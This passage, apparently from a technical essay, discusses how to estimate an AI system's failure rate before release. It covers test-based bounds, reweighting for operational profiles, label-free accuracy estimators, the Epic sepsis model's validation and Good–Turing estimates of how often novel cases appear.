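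A nuclear reactor's protection system comes close to meeting these conditions. Engineers at Sizewell B, a British power station, ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. The right response is nearly always to shut the reactor down, so failures are easy to recognize, and the software normally restarts from the same state after each shutdown. By contrast, the Stockholm café agent's errors were probably not independent, and people could reasonably disagree about whether some of its purchases were mistakes.

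When tests depend on one another, passing them can be much weaker evidence than it appears. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares the confidence an assessor gets by assuming independence with the lowest confidence consistent with some doubt about it. The two start out close together. As tests without failures accumulate, confidence under assumed independence climbs towards certainty, while the lowest confidence peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because an extremely long run of successes may be a sign that the tests keep repeating one another, as five thousand rewordings of the same refund request would.

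*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies similarly cautious reasoning to self-driving software in cases where assessors are unsure whether the recorded failures were missed detections or false alarms.

Bishop and Povyakalo relax the assumption that the tests match the mixture of cases in operation. They keep the other assumptions and divide the cases into kinds that don't overlap. If nᵢ is the number of clean tests of kind i and qᵢ is its share of cases in use, the failure rate is at most

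ln(1/α) × the largest qᵢ/nᵢ

with confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3. When the test and operational profiles match, every qᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/n and the formula reduces to the rule of three.

If every test is clean, the assessor can put an upper limit of about 3 on the expected number of failures in the tests, which is the sum of nᵢfᵢ. Many combinations of failure rates satisfy that limit. The formula assumes the worst of them, in which all the failures come from the kind with the fewest tests relative to its use. The formula is reliable if that kind has at least three tests (five for 99% confidence).

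In the worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests of five kinds. Kind 3 was expected to make up 0.2% of cases, so it got only six tests. In use it makes up 10.2%, and kind 5 is correspondingly less common. The last column gives the bound that each kind would produce if it were the worst.

| Kind | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share of use | 3 × qᵢ/nᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.10% |
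| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.08% |

The bound rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, as if the engineers had run 59 tests instead of 3,000. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, so the formula is somewhat too cautious here, but most of the increase is real. An earlier formula that averages over the kinds gives only 0.2%, far below the exact figure.

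A few extra tests of the right kind fix most of the problem. With 300 more tests of kind 3, the bound is at most 2.3 times the original if any one kind's share of use rises by ten percentage points. With 300 more tests of every kind, or 50% more tests in total, the original bound holds whichever kind's share rises by that amount. An assessor who knows almost nothing about the operational profile needs more tests. If there are 50 kinds and any of them might make up 10% of use, a bound of 0.1% requires about 300 tests of each kind without a failure, or 15,000 in all.

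### When nobody has labeled the deployment data

Sometimes a developer can collect real inputs before release, such as a month of customers' emails or scans from the hospital that wants to buy the system. The developer can run the system on them, but won't know which outputs are right until someone labels the inputs with the correct answers. Machine learning researchers have looked for ways to estimate the error rate without those labels.

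The classic theoretical result is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Call the test data the source and the deployment data the target. Then

target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The divergence measures how much the source and target inputs differ for classifiers of a given type. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier of the type could achieve. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in the two places, because no classifier can then do well in both.

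The bound is true but rarely enough to base a decision on. Large neural networks are so flexible that some pair of them will probably agree on every scan from the old machine and disagree on every scan from the new one, even if the scans differ only by a faint pattern of noise. The divergence is then 100 percentage points, so for a classifier with 5% source error, the bound on target error is 105%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. Calculating λ also requires the missing labels.

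A tighter general-purpose method isn't available either. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that no method can determine a classifier's accuracy from unlabeled data without some assumption about what has changed. An invented example shows why. Half of a clinic's patients have flu, and 90% of them cough, compared with 30% of the other patients. A crude program diagnoses flu whenever a patient coughs, so it is wrong for 20% of patients. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 78%.

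If the cause is a flu outbreak, 80% of patients now have flu and the program's error rate falls to 14%. If instead another clinic has taken over many of the patients who don't cough, a cough is as likely to mean flu as before, and the error rate rises to 22%. The unlabeled data are identical in both cases. Researchers call the first case *label shift*, because the mixture of right answers has changed, and the second *covariate shift*, because the mixture of inputs has changed while the probability of each answer for a given input has not. An assessor who knows which shift has happened can correct for it by reweighting the test results.

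#### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues nevertheless proposed an estimator that often works, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which uses the confidence score a classifier gives with each answer.

1. Run the classifier on labeled test data and count its errors. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong.
2. Find the confidence level that has the same number of cases below it. Here it is the level that separates the 100 least confident answers from the rest, say 0.7.
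3. Run the classifier on the unlabeled deployment data. If 180 of 1,000 answers have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 18%.

The 180 answers needn't be the wrong ones for the estimate to be right, as long as there are still as many high-confidence errors as low-confidence correct answers. Using the average confidence as the estimated accuracy is simpler, but it tends to be too optimistic because neural networks are usually overconfident.

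Garg and colleagues compared estimated accuracy with true accuracy on image and text data. The table gives the average gap between the two, in percentage points, for some of their tests after a standard adjustment of the confidence scores.

| Data and change | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, added blur, noise and so on | 11.9 | 3.9 |
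| Product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last two rows matter most for openness. A classifier might learn the category "bear" from some species and then meet others in use. ATC was still the best method there, but an estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points on average is little use for a release decision. Experience with other changes didn't solve the problem. When the researchers used labeled data from familiar subgroups of living things to tune a rival method, its error on new subgroups fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still worse than untuned ATC at 10.2. (These figures come from a slightly different comparison from the table's.)

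The experiments on the two text datasets used DistilBERT, a small language model that sorts passages into categories. Applying ATC to a current agent takes more work because a refund job may involve dozens of steps and has no single confidence score. The shop would have to construct a score and check on labeled jobs that low scores go with failures.

#### Agreement-on-the-line

Another approach forecasts accuracy from how often several models agree. The assessor takes a collection of neural networks trained for the same task and measures how often each pair agrees on the old data and on the new. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that plotting one rate against the other often gives a straight line, and that when it does, the networks' accuracy on the old and new data follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the assessor can fit the line to the agreement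 rates and use it to forecast a network's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on the old.

For example, suppose pairs that agree on 90% of old cases agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of old cases agree on 65% of new ones. The line through these points turns an old accuracy of 86% into a forecast of 74%. (The actual method first rescales the percentages.)

The method did better than earlier estimators in the original experiments. It also includes a partial check, since an assessor shouldn't use it if the agreement points don't form a line. The researchers didn't claim that the pattern is universal, and the method could mislead where models make the same mistakes. Several classifiers trained on the same 54 insect taxa might all give an unfamiliar stonefly the same wrong name, and their agreement would make them seem accurate.

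#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has improved these estimators, but they still depend on the kind of shift. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested them in 6,572 settings across six tasks, including skin lesions photographed at different institutions and scans from different machines. Classifiers tend to be too confident about common categories and not confident enough about rare ones, so Li and colleagues correct each category separately. They then average three estimators, choosing the combination to suit the task.

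On the three classification tasks, the estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The average error was much larger for sensitivity, the share of true cases that a classifier finds (15.8 points), and for precision, the share of its positive findings that are right (24.1 points). A clinic worried about missed cancers needs to know the sensitivity for cancer, because overall accuracy can be high even if the classifier misses most cases of a rare disease.

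Li and colleagues designed the method for changes in scanner, protocol or site. They advise users to check that the labels mean the same thing in both places and that the patients are similar. If the link between confidence and correctness may have changed, they recommend labeling a small sample from the new site.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes a setting where that link does change. Radar detectors pick out targets from clutter, the unwanted echoes from their surroundings. When the clutter changes, an echo that used to indicate a target may no longer do so, and detectors can become highly confident in wrong answers. Average confidence and ATC then give biased estimates. An estimator may also be untested on the type of shift at hand. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier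 Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that one method, LEAP, had done well under label shift but nobody had tested it under covariate shift.

If a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, labeling about 60 randomly chosen deployment cases gives an estimate with an average error of 3.1 points, the same as the best result from Li and colleagues. At a 30% error rate, the same accuracy takes about 140 labels. A random sample also works for every kind of shift, including ones that nobody suspected, as long as the sampled inputs are typical of later use. For a single release decision, spending a few afternoons labeling cases will usually be better than estimating without labels, which makes sense when each label is very expensive or when a developer has to check hundreds of sites or repeat the check every day.

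### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 of their own hospital's admissions from 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich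 reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the findings.

Much of the gap came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which differ between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

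Reweighting Epic's results to match Michigan's patients couldn't have revealed this, because those results were measured against the wrong outcome. ATC would have failed for the same reason, since its threshold is set using the original labels. Testing the model on a modest sample of Michigan patients, labeled by the definition the hospital cared about, could have exposed the problem before deployment.

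*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 47% to 83% in outside studies of Epic's first model. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the four systems, they set the alert threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

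| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

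This time the developer's forecast was fairly accurate. Epic had reported AUCs of 83% to 86%, and the second version beat the first at every site. The evidence has some weaknesses, though. The definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures, and the model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders, although sepsis rates didn't change after the model was introduced. The last row of the table shows a situation without an estimate. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

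The AUC also depends on what counts as one case. At Emory it was 90% when the researchers counted each hospital visit once, but 76% when they judged every individual score by whether the patient went on to develop sepsis during the stay. The second figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. A hospital also couldn't safely use another's settings. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

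The four sites also give a rough test of reweighting. If MetroHealth had taken Michigan's detection and false-alarm rates and adjusted only for its own lower share of sepsis patients, it would have expected 6% of alerted patients to have sepsis. The actual figure was 20%, because MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was also lower, at 4% compared with Michigan's 17%. Each site had its own tuning and threshold, which may explain part of the difference. Wong and colleagues also point out that Michigan's hospital treats more complex cases, and that the model seems better at spotting sepsis that begins outside the hospital. The category "patients without sepsis" was probably too broad for a false-alarm rate measured at one hospital to apply at the other.

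## Estimating how often something new will turn up

Reweighting corrects the mixture of situations that testers have listed, but the formula for F also needs u, the novelty rate. If the testers wrote their tests without looking at records from the deployment environment, they can take a random sample of real cases and measure u as the fraction that falls outside the system's training and tests. A sensible team will then add tests for the novel cases it found. After that, nothing in the sample is novel, but the environment may still contain many kinds of cases that the sample missed. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the share of future cases that will belong to those kinds.

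### The Good–Turing estimate

The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). Suppose the furniture shop has sorted 1,000 customer emails by kind.

1. Set one email aside and look for its kind among the other 999. If the kind isn't there, the email would have been new to someone who had read only those 999.
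2. This happens exactly when the email is the only one of its kind in the sample.
3. Repeat this for every email. The number that would have been new equals the number of kinds that occur exactly once, f₁.
4. If the emails arrive independently from a stable source, the next email is like any of those set aside. The chance that it is new is therefore about f₁/n, where n is the number of emails.

The estimate is very slightly too high on average, because it gives the chance that the next email is a new kind after reading 999 emails instead of 1,000. Statisticians call the combined probability of all the unseen kinds the *missing mass*.

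Suppose two shops each sort 1,000 messages. One takes requests through a web form, and 5 kinds occur once, so its estimated novelty rate is 0.5%. The other takes ordinary emails, and 80 kinds occur once, so its estimated rate is 8%. In the insect classifier example, the failure rate was 0.10 + 0.9u, where u is the novelty rate. That gives 10.5% for a novelty rate of 0.5% and 17.2% for one of 8%. The limit in that example was 15%, so a difference of this size could decide a release.

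### How far off the estimate can be

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n in any environment, where n is the number of cases observed. With 1,000 cases, the typical error is therefore no more than 2.5 percentage points, which is tolerable for an estimate of 8% but not for one of 0.5%.

A guarantee for a single sample is much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a result by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution of kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

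1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the email shop could conclude only that its novelty rate is below about 24%. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 250,000 emails.

*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) studies narrower intervals, which rely on approximations for large samples. A common approximation for the standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds that occur exactly twice. If 30 kinds occur twice in the email shop's sample, the standard error is 1.2 points and the 95% interval runs from 5.7% to 10.3%. For the web form, with 5 kinds that occur once and perhaps 3 that occur twice, the interval would start below zero. The normal approximation doesn't work for such small counts, and a Poisson approximation suits them better.

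Small novelty rates are the hardest to estimate. A sample in which no kind of case appears exactly once doesn't show that the rate is zero. By the rule of three, a kind that makes up 0.3% of cases could still be missing from a sample of 1,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that, without assumptions about the environment, no method can guarantee that the ratio of its estimate to the true rate approaches 1 as the sample grows. This is a problem for an assessor who needs to know whether the rate is one in ten thousand or one in a million.

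### New cases that the system handles correctly

A system may handle many new cases correctly, so the rate at which they appear doesn't show how often it will fail. Dietterich gives the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel, as an example of a new object, but a car that brakes for anything in its lane doesn't need to recognize one. ISO 21448, a standard covering hazards that arise even when no component has broken, makes a similar distinction. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and that its goal is to minimize those that are both unknown and hazardous.

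The Good–Turing estimate can also be limited to harmful novelty. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses a version that counts only the "interesting" kinds that occur once. The furniture shop could do the same by running its agent on the 80 one-off emails and having staff check the replies. If the agent gets 12 wrong, about 1.2% of future emails will be both new and mishandled. This estimates u·g directly, and staff check only 80 replies instead of 1,000. The estimate works only if the developers haven't already used those emails to adjust the agent, because otherwise the emails aren't new to it.

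### How the sorting changes the answer

All these figures depend on which cases count as the same kind. The table uses invented numbers to show the shop's 1,000 emails sorted in three ways. The agent gets 50 of the emails wrong.

| Emails are the same kind if they share | Kinds | Kinds that occur once | Estimated novelty rate | One-off emails the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A topic | 15 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
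| A topic, product and request | 160 | 80 | 8% | 12 |
| Their exact wording | 990 | 985 | 98.5% | 49 |

The shop, the emails and the agent are the same in every row. If only emails with identical wording count as the same kind, almost every email is novel, and the failure rate on novel emails is the agent's overall rate of 5%. If a shared topic is enough, almost no email is novel. But "delivery" then includes both a late sofa and a driver who broke a customer's window, and testing the agent on one shows little about how it will handle the other.

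*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows the same thing with real data, tracking the one-off share as text items are collected for several tasks. In some tasks the share falls as the collection grows, while in others it levels off or even rises. Under a fine sorting, which groups items only if their wording overlaps substantially, nearly every item is its own kind and the estimated novelty rate stays near 100%.

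In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors that two people wore. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. At each step, a larger share of the recordings belonged to kinds with few examples. In a second set of recordings, sorted more finely still, about 95% belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and argue that thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning. The match is weak evidence for this, because a fine enough sorting will produce a high figure for almost any data. They also calculated the figure from observed shares, which give unseen kinds a probability of zero. The paper presents the 95% as a Good–Turing result, but it measures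 only thin coverage of known kinds.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort three-second traffic scenarios from drone recordings of German highways into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then simulated how many scenarios they would need to be 95% sure of meeting every category, plus a hypothetical extra one that makes up 0.1% of traffic. They would need about 3,900 scenarios for 64 categories, 30,000 for 128 and 36,000 for 253. Their training set of 9,841 scenarios was therefore more than large enough for 64 categories, but only about a third of the size needed for 128.

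Those totals don't transfer directly to a real highway, because the researchers balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so its output would never include a new kind. A complaint form with an "other" box similarly hides new kinds of complaint by putting them in an existing category.

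Wiesbrock's rule for reweighting is a reasonable guide to sorting cases. It treats two cases as the same kind if the system is likely to do equally well on both. The assessor should settle the sorting rule before counting and state it with any novelty rate. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the method from identical kinds to similar ones, and estimates the chance that the next case will resemble a value that has occurred a given number of times. Its error bounds allow groups of similar cases to overlap, but they assume that the cases are independent and that the similarity rule is fixed in advance.

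### Discovery curves and heavy tails

A *discovery curve* plots the number of kinds found against the number of cases examined, and its slope is the current novelty rate. If an environment has 20 equally common kinds, the curve soon flattens, with an expected novelty rate of 0.6% after 100 cases and less than 0.004% after 200.

The number of different words in a text grows with its length, roughly following *Heaps' law*, V = K·Nᵝ, where V is the number of different words, N is the length of the text and K is a constant. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) reports that the exponent β is typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and notes similar growth outside language. With β = 0.5, four times as many cases contain twice as many kinds, and the novelty rate halves. If the email shop's 160 kinds follow this curve, lowering its novelty rate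 from 8% to 0.5% would take 256,000 emails. Such an environment has a *heavy tail*, meaning a very large number of kinds that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of cases.

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues plotted discovery curves for 1,104 hours of simulated city driving, divided into 113,767 segments. When they sorted segments only by road features and how the car drove in relation to them, every possible class had appeared after 12,233 segments. When they also included traffic, pedestrians, weather and time of day, only 26% of roughly 5,000 possible classes appeared.

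That 26% makes the environment look more open than it is. Only about 1,300 classes appeared, so no more than 1,300 can have appeared exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the novelty rate is at most 1.1%. Many of the missing classes are combinations that the simulator rarely or never produces. For example, heavy traffic never occurred at a yield sign, because the only junction with one in the maps was on a small side road.

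#### Koopman's argument about fixing failures

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that developers gain less from fixing the failures they observe when failures have a heavy tail, meaning many different rare causes. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a company testing a car for a billion miles, with one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testing finds only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

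The testers would see about 1,000 surprises in either case, but they could tell the cases apart by counting the kinds that occurred only once. With 100 kinds, there would be hardly any. With 100,000 kinds, there would be about 990, so roughly 99% of future surprises would be new. The difference would show much sooner. After only 100 surprises, about 37 kinds would have occurred once if there were 100 kinds in total, and nearly 100 if there were 100,000. A company can therefore look for evidence of Koopman's limit in its own records without waiting for a billion miles.

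Koopman's calculation assumes that each fix repairs one kind of surprise, so its result also depends on how developers sort failures into kinds. If retraining a car on one surprise also lets it handle a thousand similar ones, 100,000 kinds count as only 100. In the shop's example, fixing every failure in the sample would leave a failure rate of about 0.1% if each fix covered a whole topic, but 4.9% if each fix covered only emails with the same wording.

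In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman is pessimistic about how far fixes will generalize. Many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car that has stopped at a stop sign should drive on if a pedestrian merely has a hand on the signpost, but stay stopped if a construction worker is holding up the sign. Retraining can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses. He thinks the problem probably won't be solved in the foreseeable future, and that driverless taxis need remote human assistants for now. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) claims only that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be unaffordable if the tail is heavy.

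In Waymo's *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched logs covering 6,391,012 miles for difficult, unusual driving situations, such as animals or furniture on the road. An automated search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. This figure measures rarity rather than novelty, because the search looked mainly for types of situation the researchers had already defined. It also doesn't show whether the tail is heavy, which depends on how many different kinds of situation those miles contain.

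### Dependence, drift and attackers

The derivation of the Good–Turing estimate assumes that cases are independent, and related cases usually make the estimate too low. If a customer writes three times about the same odd problem, that kind of problem no longer counts as one seen only once, so the shop should treat the three emails as one case. Pal and colleagues' recordings contain related cases because each five-second window overlaps the next by half, so a brief unusual movement will often appear twice. Schallau and colleagues analyzed each simulated drive separately from the viewpoint of every vehicle in it, so their 113,767 segments come from only 100 random choices of map, weather and time of day.

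*Forking* (2026) uses text from a language model's training data to test a Good–Turing forecast of how often a familiar sequence of words will continue in a way that never followed it in the training text. The forecast was too low, and it was still too low when the researchers split the training text in two, so a difference between the old and new text can't be the whole explanation. The paper notes that natural text departs from the method's independence assumption.

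The estimate also depends on the environment staying stable. Chest x-rays from 2018 contained no one-off cases of COVID, so an estimate based on them could not have anticipated it. Gradual drift is easier to detect. The shop could estimate the novelty rate from its first 800 emails, in order of arrival, then count how many of the next 200 are of kinds that didn't appear in the first 800. If the estimate was 9%, it should find about 18. Finding 40 would suggest that the environment is changing or that the emails aren't independent, and the shop shouldn't rely on the estimate if either is true.

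Records from before release contain no attempts to fool the system, because nobody could reach it yet. Even a perfectly stable record of ordinary use therefore doesn't cover attackers, and the hostile share *a* needs a separate estimate based on adversarial exposure.

### Whether novelty rates have predicted failures

No published study appears to have measured a deployment's novelty rate before release and then checked whether it predicted failures. Nobody seems to have published a novelty rate for logs of language-model use, either. *Forking* is the closest substitute, but it examines training text instead of users' requests, and it tests a forecast of novelty, not of errors.

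Pal and colleagues divide a system's accuracy into one part for well-covered kinds and another for thinly covered kinds, much as the formula for F separates tested cases from novel ones. But they don't check whether the thinly covered kinds produced more errors in later use.

*Innovation* (2026) offers some theoretical support for a link. It proves, under certain assumptions, that a calibrated language model must produce false statements at a rate tied to the missing mass of its training documents. (A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur.) The proof concerns facts absent from the training data, so the furniture shop can't use it to predict how its agent will handle an unfamiliar complaint.

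For now, the estimate is most useful when a large sample of independent cases gives a low upper bound on u, which also limits how much new cases can add to F. A high estimate is harder to interpret because the new cases may be easy, so the assessor should check how the system performs on the one-off cases. Companies with old logs could test the method by estimating u·g from the first three months of a past deployment and comparing it with the share of fourth-month cases that were both new and mishandled.

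## Judging how hard new and messy situations will be

The formula for F multiplies the novelty rate u by g, the failure rate on novel cases. An assessor can measure g by running the system on the novel cases in a sample. But some situations that may arise after release, such as a change in consumer law, won't be in any earlier sample. Researchers have tried to judge in advance how hard such situations will be.

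The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a program on this problem called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Some teams added unexpected changes to test environments such as games, and others built agents to detect and cope with them. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) lists the program's eight levels of novelty. The table applies these levels to the furniture shop's refund agent, using invented examples.

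| Level | What is new | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | A thing without a will of its own | A sofa with a built-in speaker |
| 2. Agents | Someone or something that acts | A customer's shopping agent |
| 3. Actions | Something that others do | Couriers start leaving parcels with neighbors |
| 4. Relations | A fixed link between things | A sofa and its cushions come from different suppliers |
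| 5. Interactions | Behavior that affects several parties | One customer returns what another bought |
| 6. Rules | A constraint on everyone | A law extends the return period |
| 7. Goals | What others are trying to achieve | Customers haggle for fun |
| 8. Events | A chain of changes that nobody intended | A flood at the warehouse delays every order |

SAIL-ON began with objects and left rules, goals and events for its third phase. These levels run from single things to complex phenomena, but they don't rank difficulty, which the researchers labeled separately as easy, medium or hard. A new rule, such as a longer return period, may require changing one number in the shop's policy, while a new object, such as a sofa with a speaker, could raise awkward questions about which warranty applies. The levels are more useful as a checklist for whoever writes the operational design domain (ODD). Asking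 what new goals customers might have could have helped a team think of haggling before Anthropic's office shop opened.

### Measuring the complexity of an environment

Related work tries to score whole environments. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) divides complexity into two parts. *Intrinsic* complexity does not depend on the system doing the task. It comes from the things, agents and rules in the environment and the possible ways to complete the task. *Extrinsic* complexity depends on the system's goals, plans, hardware and software. For example, a rock in the path matters to a robot vacuum cleaner but not to a bulldozer.

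They propose three measures that should apply to any environment:

- *Dimensionality* is the size of the problem, such as the number of possible states or sequences of moves. With b choices per move and d moves, there are bᵈ sequences. The researchers use the logarithm because the numbers are so large.
- *Sparsity* is how rare success is among all possible attempts.
- *Diversity* is how hard the information is to summarize. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely.

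Their motivating example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that Wilson, McMahon and Aha described in 2014. In its simulator, a change in the sensor readings always meant that something relevant had changed. At sea, noise produced many different readings of what was effectively the same situation, so the vehicle kept finding discrepancies between its readings and its model of the world, and kept replanning. A robot in that state can freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its operators. The engineers fixed the problem by grouping readings into ranges, so small variations no longer counted as changes.

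Doctor and colleagues explain this as an increase in dimensionality and diversity from the simulator to the sea, which is reasonable, but the explanation came after the failure. The engineers might have predicted the trouble with a simpler measurement, by lowering the sensors into the water, keeping everything else still, and counting how often the planning software reported a change.

The framework's case studies cover games such as tic-tac-toe and Monopoly, a version of Minecraft, and datasets of handwritten digits, photographs and irises. They describe these environments without forecasting how often any system will fail in them. The case study of CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, comes closest to testing such a forecast. The researchers raised gravity from 9.8 to 250 meters per second squared, a change that had roughly halved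 a standard learning agent's average performance in earlier experiments. The share of successful action sequences fell only from 11.7% to 11.2%. The entropy of the agent's observations fell from 20.6 to 17.6, which would suggest a slightly simpler environment. Dimensionality shouldn't change, because the cart and pole have the same possible positions and speeds. Someone using only these measures would have expected the higher gravity to make little difference.

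The number of possible attempts is also a poor measure of difficulty for an agent that doesn't act at random. In the Minecraft example, an agent stands 12 steps from a tree and has 13 steps to reach it and chop it, with 43 possible actions at each step. Only 792 sequences succeed, or about one in two billion billion, yet walking to a tree is easy for any agent that can see it. A large environment doesn't necessarily make the task harder either. If the agent needs wood from one tree, the task is no harder in a forest of a million trees than in a forest of ten.

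The framework was meant to compare environments, but its measures aren't comparable between them. Sparsity is the share of action sequences that succeed in CartPole, but for handwritten digits it is in effect the share of each image that is blank. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical entropy is 0.09 for the digits and 0.93 for the photographs, but Doctor and colleagues count both as low diversity because they consider diversity greatest near 0.5.

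Some evidence suggests that complexity predicts performance when the tasks are alike. Doctor and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Remus and Ziegelmayer, who found that a standard text classifier did worse on kinds of text with rarer words and a richer vocabulary. The framework leaves open whether the link holds across different kinds of task. For now, an assessor could reasonably use the three measures to notice that a simulator is simpler than the real environment, but not to estimate g.

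### Comparing solutions before and after a change

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, forecast how hard changes to a game would be to cope with and tested the forecast. They used Science Birds, a clone of the video game Angry Birds, in which the player has to destroy all the pigs in a level. They reasoned that a change is hard to cope with if it removes many of the ways to win or moves them far from the old ones.

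For each of 12 novelties, the method works as follows:

1. Take 100 levels of the game and make a second version of each that includes the novelty.
2. Let 50 agents that act at random explore both versions for 100 episodes, and record every sequence of actions that wins.
3. Compare winning sequences of the same length, matching each one with the nearest in the other version. The gap between two sequences runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible).
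4. Add the total of these gaps to the number of solutions lost, and divide by the larger number of solutions.

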